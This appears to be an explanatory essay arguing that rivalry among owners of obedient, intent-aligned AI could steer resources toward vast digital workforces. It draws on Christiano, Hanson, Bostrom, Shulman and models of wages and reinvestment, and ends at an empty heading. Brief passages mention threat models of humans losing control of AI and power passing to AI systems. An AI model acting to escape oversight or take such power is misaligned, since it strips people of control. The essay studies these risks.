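# Competition among owners of obedient AI and the growth of digital populations

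## Obedient AI and the argument that rivalry undoes its protection

Much research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) aims to build systems that do what their owners want and pursue no goals of their own. If it succeeds, no AI will decide for itself to take land, energy or money from humans and give them to other machines. Competition among owners could still cause much the same transfer, even if nobody wanted it and every AI obeyed. If many people and organisations each command obedient AI, those who copy their AI workers and reinvest the earnings fastest may come to hold most of the world's resources, and may keep using them to create more AI workers.

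### What obedience means

The relevant property is intent alignment. An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants, where the principal is the person or organisation it serves. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He used the more specific name, intent alignment, in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan.

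The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its competence. Christiano compares the aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the employer wants. Such an assistant can still misread an instruction or overlook a side effect. Suppose the AI believes that H likes apples and buys some, but H prefers oranges. The AI has made a mistake, but it is still aligned because it was trying to do what H wants. It would also try to find out what H wants, and would ask whenever the answer seemed worth the interruption. "Obedient" is therefore a loose word for this AI, since it tries to do what H wants and doesn't just follow commands to the letter.

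Other writers use "alignment" more broadly. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, applies the word to whole economies and states, which are aligned to the extent that they give humans what humans want. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) traces disputes over the term to disagreements about which threats matter most and whether to stress AI's benefits or its harms. A world in which rivalry drains resources away from human purposes would be misaligned in the broad sense of Kulveit and colleagues, even though every AI in it could be aligned throughout in Christiano's sense.

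His definition also puts no limit on what the principal may want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a fully aligned AI would work towards bad outcomes if the humans it serves have thoughtless or malicious goals. The argument from rivalry requires only a wish to outgrow one's competitors, which many decent organisations have.

### Digital workers, digital minds and brain emulations

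A digital worker is a running copy of an AI, or of an emulated brain, that does productive work, whether or not it feels anything. A digital mind is a digital system with experiences or interests that matter for its own sake, so a population of a billion digital workers might consist entirely of digital minds or include none. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) have in mind machines with conscious experiences, desires and a capacity to reason, though they note that some accounts of moral status do not require consciousness.

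A brain emulation, or em, is a software copy of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagines an economy based on ems. He supposes that engineers scan a brain, run a model with the same connections on a fast computer, train the resulting worker for a job and then copy it a million times.

An em has to do more than imitate. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from emulation, which also reproduces their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on somebody's diary can copy the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would either recall the memory or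 report that it had none. Human ems remain a distant prospect. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of adult fruit fly brains, but as of 2025 no method could record every spike of every neuron in any animal's brain.

Hanson assumed that ems would come first, while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human abilities. That order now looks wrong, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) already describes AI coding agents as crucial to AI engineering. His economic argument still applies, because it depends on cheap copying, which both technologies would offer. But an em would start with the wishes of the person whose brain it copies, so its owner could not take its loyalty for granted. AI built to be intent-aligned is therefore a clearer example of obedient AI.

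### Why obedience looks like a protection

Shulman and Bostrom show why an AI that acts on its own view of what is best for everyone, rather than obeying an owner, might favour digital minds over humans. If the energy that sustains one human for one month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, each month of human life would use as much energy as 120 months of digital life. If those digital lives were as good as human ones, an AI that maximised total welfare would have a strong reason to favour them. That reason would be stronger if some digital minds were super-beneficiaries, beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom observe that, on a simple utilitarian view, all resources ought to go to such beings once they exist, and humanity ought to perish if it is no longer useful. They do not recommend this, and they spend much of their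 paper looking for ways to avoid it.

An intent-aligned AI could set out the same reasoning fluently and still leave the resources where they are. It moves them only if its principal wants it to. This is a real protection, but it covers only one of three possible causes of a transfer:

- **The AI's own judgement.** The AI concludes that digital minds have the better claim, and acts on that conclusion against its principal's wishes. Intent alignment rules this out by definition.
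- **A principal's moral conviction.** An owner comes to believe that digital minds have the better claim and directs the AI accordingly. Obedience offers no defence, since the AI is doing exactly what its owner wants.
- **Competition among principals.** Owners want profit, security or a larger estate for their heirs. They run more digital workers because the workers earn money, and the owners who do so most persistently grow fastest. Nobody has to hold any view about what digital minds deserve.

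Moral conviction leaves considerable room for compromise. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a division that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare would rate this about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might rate it more than 90% as good as keeping everything for themselves, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. An owner acting on principle could therefore set aside the human share and lose almost nothing. But if competitive pressure drives the decision, the owner may have no such principle to appeal to, and may fear that a rival will use whatever the owner gives away.

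According to the argument from rivalry, the transfer goes ahead even if owners keep the peace, respect one another's property and remain in command of their machines. The argument therefore does not depend on the conquest or loss of control that other work warns about. *Misalignment or misuse?* raises the danger that one of several humans with access to very powerful AI might use it to subjugate the others. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race between the United States and China could trigger a war, or end with humans losing control of AI altogether.

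Kulveit and colleagues also deny that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is sufficient, and they expect competitors to displace anyone who holds back. But they allow for much power passing to the AI systems themselves, partly because machine labour may become too fast and complex for anyone to oversee. In the argument from rivalry, power stays with human principals, but it moves among them and is put to different uses.

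### Labour, values and the things valued

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains how humans could direct an economy in which nobody needs their work by distinguishing between labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When a parent hires a security guard to protect the children while they sleep, the guard supplies the labour, the parent's care for the children directs it, and the children are what the parent values. The children don't have to do the work or give the orders.

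In most jobs today, the same person does the work, chooses it partly for their own reasons, and lives on the wage. Obedient AI could separate these roles. Machines would do the work according to human wishes, and the proceeds would go to whatever humans care about, including people who earn nothing. Human values could then still govern the economy even if human labour were worthless. Christiano (2014), in *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, expects wages to fall very far and says that, in the optimistic case, humans would receive wealth mainly because they own some of the machines.

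The weak point is the word "human", which covers owners who spend their earnings very differently. A pension fund and a manufacturing conglomerate might start out with equal numbers of digital workers, all of them obedient. The fund pays most of its earnings to retired people, while the conglomerate spends most of its earnings on chips and electricity to run more workers. If this goes on for long enough, the conglomerate will own most of the workers, and most of the energy the two control will go to keeping digital workers running. The retired people's share will shrink because the conglomerate's grows, even though the conglomerate takes nothing from them.

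Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, describes resources as controlled by values instead of people, meaning only that the resources are used to serve those values. In these terms, obedience makes each machine serve its owner's values, but it does not determine how much of the world each set of values controls.

However, the conglomerate's human owners may one day stop expanding and spend their fortune on people. The resources stay in the digital workforce only as long as the owners keep reinvesting, whether because they fear their rivals or because they have come to value growth for its own sake.

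### The argument in seven premises

Stating the full argument requires three more terms. A digital worker's running cost is the cost of its hardware, energy and upkeep. A principal's reinvestment rate is the share of income the principal puts into further growth. An expander is a principal who puts more into growth than rivals do.

1. Copying workers pays: an additional digital worker earns its owner more than it costs to run, so owners keep adding them.
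2. Principals differ lastingly in their reinvestment rates, and the differences compound.
3. Principals who spend on humans cannot fully imitate expanders.
4. The contest lasts long enough for the compounding to matter.
5. Humans lose something important as their share of resources shrinks.
6. The gains go to beings that matter morally, or to none.
7. No agreement or law stops the process.

The conclusion is that most resources end up with expanders and go into running digital workers, which seriously harms humans even though every AI has done what its owner wanted.

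Hanson's em economy is a detailed case for premise 1. Christiano's essay on capital accumulation supports premise 2 with a simple model in which the share of resources held by non-investors gradually falls until people with very patient values control the great majority. Trammell and Patel (2025) reach a similar result from the economics of inequality in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They argue that once AI can truly replace labour, almost everything will eventually belong to those among the initially wealthy, or their heirs, who save most and invest for the long run, unless governments tax capital heavily. However, their subject is inequality between humans, and premise 1 is still needed to get from a very unequal world to one full of digital workers.

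The prediction depends on premises 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, any of which could be false. If copying is not profitable, wealth may still shift towards heavy savers, but it will not produce a vast digital workforce. If all principals reinvest at the same rate and earn the same returns, their shares do not change. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, that humans with aligned AI can match any rival's strategy for gaining influence, applies to premise 3. If it holds, owners who care about humans can expand now and spend later. A short contest would shift some wealth, but not most of it. An agreement that owners kept could halt the process even if the rest of the argument were true.

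The prediction needs all five premises to hold, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each premise had an independent four-in-five chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about one in three. This figure is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the premises are not fully independent. For example, the contest may be more likely to drag on in a world that cannot agree on limits.

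Premises 5 and 6 concern how good or bad the outcome would be. One can accept the prediction but reject premise 5. Hanson comes close to doing this, since humans in his em economy lose almost all their jobs yet live comfortably on its margins. Premise 6 depends on what the digital workers' lives are like. If their lives are good, an impartial observer might count the transfer as a gain, even a very large one. If they feel nothing and have no interests, humans will have lost their share without benefiting anyone. If they suffer, the outcome is worse than in either of the other cases.

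These two premises do have some bearing on the prediction, though, because people who expect to lose a great deal have a reason to press for limits while they can still get them. A more convincing case for premise 5 therefore makes premise 7 harder to take for granted.

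## Why copyable workers multiply until they earn only their running costs

The first premise, that copying workers is profitable, comes largely from Robin Hanson, who began studying the economics of copyable minds in the 1990s. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) is about "uploads", his earlier name for ems. His reasoning starts with a single worker and uses little more than supply and demand.

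### From one trained worker to a crowded market

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who exists as software. Every human lawyer takes years to train, but once this lawyer is trained, her skills are in a file, and any copy of it can start work at once. If somebody offers to pay for a copy, the lawyer agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, though she has no particular wish for more versions of herself. The copy will earn a lawyer's wages, so it could even borrow the money for its own computer and repay the loan from its earnings.

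As long as a copy of an uploaded lawyer earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by funding another. Each new copy adds to the supply of legal work and lowers its price a little. Copying continues until the wage reaches the lowest income at which any capable lawyer will agree to be copied. Most uploads may refuse well before that point, but Hanson observes that a few willing ones are enough to bring wages down, provided there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. Many of the original lawyers then lose their jobs even though the number of lawyers has risen, and a large fraction of working lawyers are copies of one person. The same happens more slowly in trades that no upload has learned yet, as lenders fund copies who intend to learn them.

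Hanson later gave a formula for the wage in an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* In symbols, it is

w = h + T/n + e

where h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training one em for the job, n is the number of trained copies, and e is whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of work. The middle term soon becomes negligible in a large occupation. If training costs $1 million, each of 100 copies has to earn back $10,000 of it over its career, but each of a million copies has to earn back only $1.

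In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its utilities once engineers have scanned about 1,000 humans to make competing ems and found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. Talented workers would no longer earn much more than others, because the best lawyer would be as easy to copy as the worst. Employers would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than today, Hanson writes in a passage Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib.

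### A worked example

Some invented figures show how far copying might go. Suppose that labour receives 70% of the value of output, and that the supply of everything else, such as land, buildings and machines, stays fixed. In the standard textbook formula, known as Cobb-Douglas, output is then proportional to N^0.7, where N is the size of the workforce relative to its starting level. The marginal product of labour, which is what one more worker adds to output, is proportional to N^−0.3. Let it start at $60,000 a year, and let a copy cost $1,000 a year to run. Copying stops paying when

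60,000 × N^−0.3 = 1,000

so N = 60^(1/0.3), or about 850,000. The workforce grows about 850,000-fold.

Most of that growth comes late, when the profit on each copy is already small. When the workforce has grown about 390-fold, a copy still produces $10,000 a year. When it has grown about 84,000-fold, a copy produces $2,000, and the workforce must grow another tenfold before that falls to $1,000.

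Total output rises about 14,000-fold. The workers' running costs take up 70% of it, and the other 30% goes to the owners of the land, buildings and machines, whose income also rises about 14,000-fold. The owners can therefore be very rich while the workers earn only their running costs.

### Workers with no wish to multiply

The lenders' interest in profit drove the copying in Hanson's example, since the lawyer did not care whether she had copies. That interest would also shape the population. Hanson expects investors to seek out "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values", because they are the most likely to repay. Uploads who copied themselves just because they liked having copies would become more numerous for a while, but would then fall behind those who copied only when it was profitable, in both wealth and numbers.

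With obedient AI, investors don't need to search for willing workers. An em has a minimum wage it will accept, whereas an intent-aligned AI works for whatever its principal chooses to spend on it. The owner adds copies until one more would bring in only what it costs to run. This is the same stopping point as before, except that no worker holds out for more than its running cost. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* uses a formal model and finds the same wage whether the machines are autonomous and repay their debts or investors own them outright.

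Ownership decides who keeps the surplus. When a copy in the example produces $10,000 a year, $9,000 remains after running costs. A debt-free em that owned itself would keep that money, but an obedient worker's owner takes it. The surplus on each copy disappears as copying continues, which is why Hanson told io9 that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence. An owner who also holds land and machines keeps collecting the 30% share.

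Caplan (2016) expects a large majority of ems to be slaves in effect, because humans would choose which brains to copy and could pick docile ones. He adds that owners could run a few dozen copies under harsh incentives to learn what an em was capable of, then demand the same from the rest. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that most people in history were not slaves even when competition was strong, and that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical work. They disagree about how to get effort out of a mind with its own wishes. An owner of obedient AI doesn't have this problem, and would make at least as many copies as the employers either economist describes.

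### How quickly the economy could grow

Today, factories can make machines much faster than families can raise workers. In his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) pointed out that a person with 1,000 machines is not much more productive than a person with 500. If factories can also make the workers, labour and machines can grow together, and a shortage of workers no longer slows growth.

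*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* puts numbers on the change. Output depends on general technology, labour, ordinary computers, and all other capital. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines able to replace them. Before such machines are worth buying, the growth rate of output is

(g_A + α g_H + γ g_C) / (1 − β − γ)

Here g_A is the growth rate of general technology, g_H that of the human population, and g_C the rate at which computers get cheaper. The exponents α, β and γ measure how strongly output responds to labour, other capital and computers. Once machines do the work of humans, labour is in effect another kind of computer. The α then moves across to join γ, and the formula becomes

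(g_A + (α + γ) g_C) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He lets technology improve by 1% a year, the human population grow by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Halving every two years is a fall of about 29% a year, or 35% as the continuously compounded rate the formula uses. The first formula then gives growth of 4.3% a year and the second 45%, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Part of the jump occurs because labour now expands at the pace of computer technology instead of human births. Growth is slower if some jobs remain exclusively human, for instance because customers want to be served by a real person, but Hanson's example of such an economy still doubles every 27 months.

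He calls these estimates conservative, and several of his assumptions are, including that technological progress stays steady as the economy grows. But he also assumes that new machines start work as soon as someone pays for them and never wear out, which makes the estimates less conservative.

*The Age of Em* estimates a much shorter doubling time of a few weeks. Hanson bases this on how long today's factories would take to duplicate their own mass and on the pattern of past jumps in growth, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. For example, some 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in five weeks.

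In a list of ten criticisms for Econlib (2016), Caplan calls this estimate the book's "single craziest claim". He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning laws, natural resources, suitable locations, and crucial tasks that ems do badly and humans would have to do at their usual speed. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that people could have made the same case against the earlier jumps in growth, and that any city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world.

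Caplan has the stronger case on the evidence, because two or three past jumps are a small sample and a printer that makes half its parts is far from an economy that makes all of its own. But slow growth would not stop the copying. An owner whose extra worker earns $60,000 and costs $1,000 will want another whether factories take a month or ten years to double the supply of hardware. Slow growth matters more to the premise about how long the contest lasts.

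### Why Malthus was wrong about humans

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Population and incomes have both risen enormously since then, which seems to refute him, so a sceptic could reasonably ask why his theory should hold for software.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, replies that humans have escaped the Malthusian trap for two reasons, neither of which would apply to uploads. One is that human preferences are out of evolutionary equilibrium. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly anyone does, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and for raising children but no great desire to have descendants as such. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. The other reason is that human biology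 limits how fast people can reproduce. A couple can produce about one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity.

Output has therefore been able to grow faster than population. Bostrom (2009) puts population growth at just over 1% a year and average economic growth over the preceding three decades at about 3%. Uploads, by contrast, could copy themselves almost instantly, and the copies would start as adults. Bostrom suggests their numbers might double in days or less. A government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and put no limit on copying would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew. Even Caplan, who calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans, grants in his Econlib post that it applies well once minds can be copied like software.

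Bostrom's reply is even stronger for obedient AI. His uploads have to want copies of themselves, or evolve until they do. Owners of AI already want profit, so nobody's preferences have to change. His doubling time of days is less secure, because every running copy needs a computer. Once owners have filled the idle computers, the workforce can grow only as fast as factories make new ones, so wages might take years to fall.

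### Copies that accept deletion

Emulations might also differ in how much work they get out of each computer. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that the most productive would be those willing to be deleted. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

- **Freshness.** Human productivity varies greatly with tiredness, distraction and boredom, and sleepers produce nothing. A superorganism could save an em at its sharpest moment, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.
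- **Experiment.** Trainers could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them all, keep the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.
- **Loyalty.** Experience might gradually change a copy's values. Deleting each copy after a limited time and starting again from the saved state would prevent this.

When most workers barely cover their costs, a modest lead in productivity can be enough to displace the rest. Suppose ordinary ems earn $1,000 a year from hardware that rents for $1,000, while a superorganism earns $1,100 from the same hardware. The superorganism can keep renting more hardware until the price approaches $1,100, and by then ordinary ems can't earn enough to pay the rent.

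Hanson accepts part of this. He told io9 that an em who works for eight hours and then ends needs only a third as much hardware per hour worked as one who also rests for sixteen. In *The Age of Em*, such short-lived copies do most of the work, and whatever they might have learned from it is lost. But in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he doubts that shared values are needed. An em could agree before being copied that its copy's life will end when the copy can no longer pay to keep running, and ordinary contracts and property rights would then secure most of the gains. Constantly returning to one saved version also has drawbacks, because copies that adapt to different tasks may be impossible to merge, and the version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist.

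An intent-aligned AI does not resist deletion if its principal wants it deleted, so obedient AI would give every principal the willingness to be deleted that Shulman's superorganisms have to select for. When every competitor has this advantage, it doesn't help one outbid another, but it makes labour cheaper for all of them, so copying continues further before it stops being profitable. Using fresh copies would also bring a smaller gain than it would for ems, because software that never needed sleep doesn't lose working hours to it.

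Obedience makes every principal's AIs equally willing to be copied and deleted, but principals with more copies would still gain more from experiments. A principal with a million copies to spare can test more training methods than one with a hundred. Shulman notes that some improvements might work only in the lineage where they were discovered, and the more of these there are, the greater the advantage that accumulates. Principals who all rent the same system from one developer would share such discoveries, while those who build their own would not.

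### How sensitive the result is

The figure of 850,000 depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change to the worked example | What a copy earns when copying stops | Growth of the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | 850,000-fold |
| Wages settle at four times running cost | $4,000 | 8,300-fold |
| One owner controls all copying | about $1,430 | 260,000-fold |
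| Scarcity raises running cost to $6,000 | $6,000 | 2,200-fold |
| Labour's share is 0.5 instead of 0.7 | $1,000 | 3,600-fold |

The second row uses the upper end of Hanson's range in *The Age of Em*, where wages stop falling at four times running cost. The final workforce is then about a hundred times smaller than if wages fell all the way to running cost, but still thousands of times larger than at the start.

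### An owner who holds back

An owner with no rivals would stop copying early, because each additional worker lowers the price of all the others' work. In the third row of the table, this owner makes about $430 a year on each copy, whereas owners in full competition make only the ordinary return on their hardware. Hanson suggested in 1994 that a family of copies might limit itself in this way by deciding centrally how many members to create. Shulman adds that a superorganism could limit its numbers without legal enforcement, since none of its members would defy the limit, and could spend the profits on further experiments.

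Obedient AI would make such discipline easy within one organisation, but rivals are harder to control. If two equal owners each choose how many copies to run, taking the other's number as given, the workforce in the example grows about 490,000-fold. If they compete on price instead, wages fall to running cost. A single stolen copy is also enough to start a competing workforce. Restraint therefore lasts only while nobody else has a close substitute, and even a secure monopolist in this example multiplies the workforce 260,000-fold.

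### Land, energy and the work that machines cannot do

The example holds buildings and machines fixed, although a huge digital workforce would obviously build more of both. Matthew Barnett, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, has set out a wage model that lets them grow. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He starts from output Y = A L^a K^b, where A is technology, L is labour and K is capital. A worker's wage in a competitive market equals the marginal product of labour:

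w = a A L^(a−1) K^b

Adding AGI workers increases labor (L) and lowers the wage, while more capital or better technology raises it. Whether the wage rises or falls therefore depends largely on which grows fastest, and Barnett thinks AGI might at first. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking.

If labour and capital grow in step, the effect on wages depends on the sum of a and b. If the sum is 1, the wage stays constant. If some essential input such as land cannot grow, the sum is less than 1 and the wage falls as the economy expands. The fall can be very gradual. With a sum of 0.9, each doubling of workers and capital together lowers the wage by about 7%, so it would take 59 doublings to bring a $60,000 wage down to $1,000. Capital growth therefore delays the point at which workers earn only their running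 costs, and makes the eventual workforce vastly larger.

Technology could postpone the fall in wages further. Barnett considers it plausible that AGI will speed up innovation enough to keep wages rising for many years. He does not expect this to last, because technology must eventually run into physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. After innovation slows, scarce land and energy would push wages down as they did before the Industrial Revolution. Wages could then fall to the cost of the energy an AGI needs, which could be well below the cost of feeding a human. Barnett guesses that human wages have about a one-in-three chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

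He also answers economists who invoke comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The principle shows that humans would still have something worth selling, but it doesn't set a minimum price.

The economist Pascual Restrepo is more hopeful about wages, though not about labour's share of income. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) models an economy in which computing power keeps growing until AGI does all the work essential to growth. A human worker then earns the value of the computing power needed to replicate that person's work, yet total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines a small group of workers who withdraw into a zone without AGI and produce as people used to. They would earn their old wages there, so a competitive economy must pay workers as a whole at least as much. But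 the proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if land or energy is scarce too, because the people in the zone would have to bid for it against AGI.

So Restrepo and Barnett disagree mainly about whether AGI can expand the supply of land and energy for long enough. Restrepo's figures suggest that computing capacity could grow a great deal, but that using this potential would be a huge undertaking. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second, a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18, and the long-run limit at perhaps 10^54, so all of today's computers together could run between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If each worker needed as much computing power as a brain, multiplying a workforce of one billion by 850,000 would take roughly 10^31 to 10^33 operations per second, at least ten billion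 times present capacity. Energy might not stay cheap throughout such an expansion, so the row with a running cost of $6,000 may be more realistic than the first.

A shortage of energy or computers limits the number of workers but does not leave them better paid. As more owners compete for these resources, the cost of running a copy rises and the value of its work falls until the two are equal. The increase in running costs goes to whoever owns the scarce resource.

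Tasks that machines cannot do would be a more serious obstacle. *We Won't be Missed* assumes that some finite amount of computing power can replicate any human job, including physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) questions this, citing the long-standing observation that mathematics is easier to automate than perception and movement. If essential physical work needs very large amounts of computing power, humans may keep doing it for a long time. They would do it forever if no amount were enough or if computing capacity stopped growing. Human workers would then be a fixed input like land, and each extra digital worker would add less. The last row of the table gives a rough idea of the effect.

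None of these objections eliminates the initial gap between $60,000 and $1,000, and an owner who sees it has a reason to copy. Rapid innovation even widens the gap. It is therefore safer to predict that digital workers will multiply than that they will end up earning only their running costs, which might take a very long time. In Hanson's formal model, the cost of a machine worker also includes interest on the price of its hardware, so even the last copy worth making earns its owner an ordinary return, which the owner can spend or invest in more hardware.

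## How differences in reinvestment shift wealth between rival owners

An owner who spends all the income from a digital workforce keeps the same amount of wealth, while an owner who reinvests it grows richer. The second premise of the argument from rivalry is that such differences last and compound, which makes them a form of selection. This resembles natural selection, but it acts on policies for using income instead of genes, and a successful policy increases its owner's property rather than the number of copies of itself.

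Selection among owners requires that their wealth grow at different rates, that these differences last, and that gains compound. The differences last if an owner that outgrows its rivals in one decade will probably do so in the next, even under new management. Gains compound if whatever an owner adds this year earns a return next year. The faster-growing owner's share of the combined wealth then approaches 100 percent. If gains didn't compound, an owner that added $2 million a year against a rival's $1 million would end up with only about two thirds, however long they continued.

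### The share formula

Suppose that the expanders' holdings grow at a continuously compounded rate a, and everyone else's at a lower rate b. After t years, the ratio of the expanders' holdings to everyone else's has grown by a factor of

exp((a − b)t)

If the expanders started with a share s of all wealth, their share is now

s / (s + (1 − s) exp(−(a − b)t))

Expanders who start with 1% of wealth hold one dollar for every 99 that others hold. They reach half when the ratio of their wealth to others' has grown by a factor of 99. If their wealth grows continuously at rate a and others' at rate b, this happens when (a − b)t is about 4.6, where t is the time in years. That takes about 230 years if the rates are 10% and 8% a year, and about 23 years if they are 100% and 80%. Going from half to 99% takes the same amount of time again.

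Each growth rate is the return on capital multiplied by the reinvestment rate. In both examples the expanders reinvest everything and the others reinvest four fifths, so the examples differ only in the return. In a faster economy the expanders reach half of the total sooner, but the amount of growth required is the same. By the time they hold half, their holdings have grown about 9.5 billion-fold, which is 33 doublings, and everyone else's have grown about 96 million-fold. How long the contest can last depends on whether the physical world has room for that many doublings.

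Starting with a small share of wealth delays expanders less than it might seem. Those who begin with a millionth of all wealth take only three times as long to reach half of it as those who begin with a hundredth.

### Imitation and the replacement of leaders

Compounding shifts wealth toward owners who reinvest more, even if no owner changes its behavior. A policy of expansion can also spread because other owners adopt it. A pension fund that sees a conglomerate growing faster may decide to pay out less and buy more chips. If its managers refuse, its trustees may replace them, just as shareholders can replace a chief executive and voters can replace a government.

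Owners changing their policies could shift wealth to expanders much faster than compounding would. If 5% of the remaining owners switched to expansion each year, expanders would control half of all wealth in 13 or 14 years, even if nobody's holdings grew faster than anyone else's. Unlike compounding, these switches could leave each owner's share of wealth unchanged and still reduce what humans receive. The pension fund might keep its original share, but its retired members would receive less because the fund would be spending their money on hardware.

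Bostrom argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that powers that expect rivals to outcompete them may cut back on the activities they value before any rival has overtaken them. This could bring about almost at once an outcome that selection would take ages to produce. He adds that a government can hold back those trying to expand within its own country, but if this makes the country less productive, selection resumes among countries.

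Economists have mostly studied compounding rather than imitation. In their survey *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) set imitation aside, partly because investors in well-developed financial markets may trade much faster than they learn from one another. They expect learning to matter more in a slow market, such as housing in Ithaca, New York. Principals who build power stations and chip factories are closer to the slow case, because each project takes years and rivals have time to notice it.

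### Why the most patient owner ends up with the capital

Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that if households differ in patience, the most patient will eventually own all the capital. Becker (1980) proved this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*.

One household might postpone spending only for a return of at least 3% a year, while another requires 5%. Both save while capital is scarce and earns 8%. Their saving makes capital more abundant, so its return falls. Once the return drops below 5%, the less patient household starts to spend its capital, while the more patient one keeps saving until the return reaches 3%. At that return, the less patient household continues to spend its capital until it has only its wages left.

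The model assumes that households can always fall back on wages, but these might be worth very little once digital workers compete for the same jobs. It also assumes that each household takes the return on capital as given, which is hard to believe of a household that owns everything. An owner large enough to notice that its own saving lowers the return has a reason to save less, much as a monopolist has a reason to limit copying. The return then stays higher, and less patient owners may find it worth keeping some capital.

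Real owners also face uncertainty, and some judge it better than others. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, asked whether markets favour investors with accurate beliefs. They found that in any efficient allocation, in an economy of limited size, patience and accuracy alone determine who survives. Willingness to take risks makes no difference. Their survey combines the two traits in a survival index:

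s = log β − I

Here β is the discount factor, the value an investor puts today on one unit of satisfaction next year. The term I measures how far the investor's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero if the two match. The consumption of any investor whose index is below the highest in the market dwindles towards nothing.

Suppose each year's investment returns depend on a fair coin toss. One investor has a discount factor of 0.95 and knows the odds, so their index is −0.0513. Another has a discount factor of 0.97 but thinks heads will come up 60% of the time. This error lowers their index by 0.0204, to −0.0509, so the more patient investor narrowly wins despite being wrong about the odds. If they put the chance of heads at 65%, the error would lower their index by 0.047 and the better-informed investor would win. If all principals can consult equally good AI forecasters, such errors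 should shrink, and patience would matter more to the outcome.

The result depends on two conditions that a world of rapid AI growth might not meet. One is that markets are complete, so that investors can trade claims on every possible outcome. If they cannot, over-optimistic buyers may push an asset's price so high that a well-informed investor prefers to spend now and saves too little to stay in the market. The survey also reports an incomplete market in which a trader with correct beliefs and great patience disappears.

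The other condition is that the economy stays within fixed bounds. If it grows without limit, the winner also depends on how quickly each owner's enjoyment of extra consumption fades. Blume and Easley represent this with a number δ, which is higher when enjoyment fades more slowly. In an economy growing at a rate g, the survival index gains an extra term, δg. For example, one owner might discount the future at 3% a year and have a δ of 0, while another discounts it at 5% and has a δ of 0.5. If both have correct beliefs, the more patient owner takes everything in an economy of fixed size, but the less patient one does if the economy grows by more than 4% a year. Fast enough growth would therefore favour owners whose enjoyment fades slowly, even over more patient ones.

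Neither trait has to come from a person's psychology. The survey finds that when investors simply follow fixed rules, the market favours the rule that makes its user's share of wealth grow fastest. Expanders need only follow such a rule, for whatever reason.

The survey describes a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that aim to pay their owners the most valuable stream of dividends are almost certain to fail eventually. Other policies give a firm some chance of lasting forever, and the firms that last attract new investment. If newcomers try a wide enough range of policies, nearly all the firms that remain after a long time will be ones that did not do the best they could for their owners. In contrast, Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that competition gives resources to firms that happen to maximise their returns and takes them from the rest.

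### Why the rich have not already bought everything

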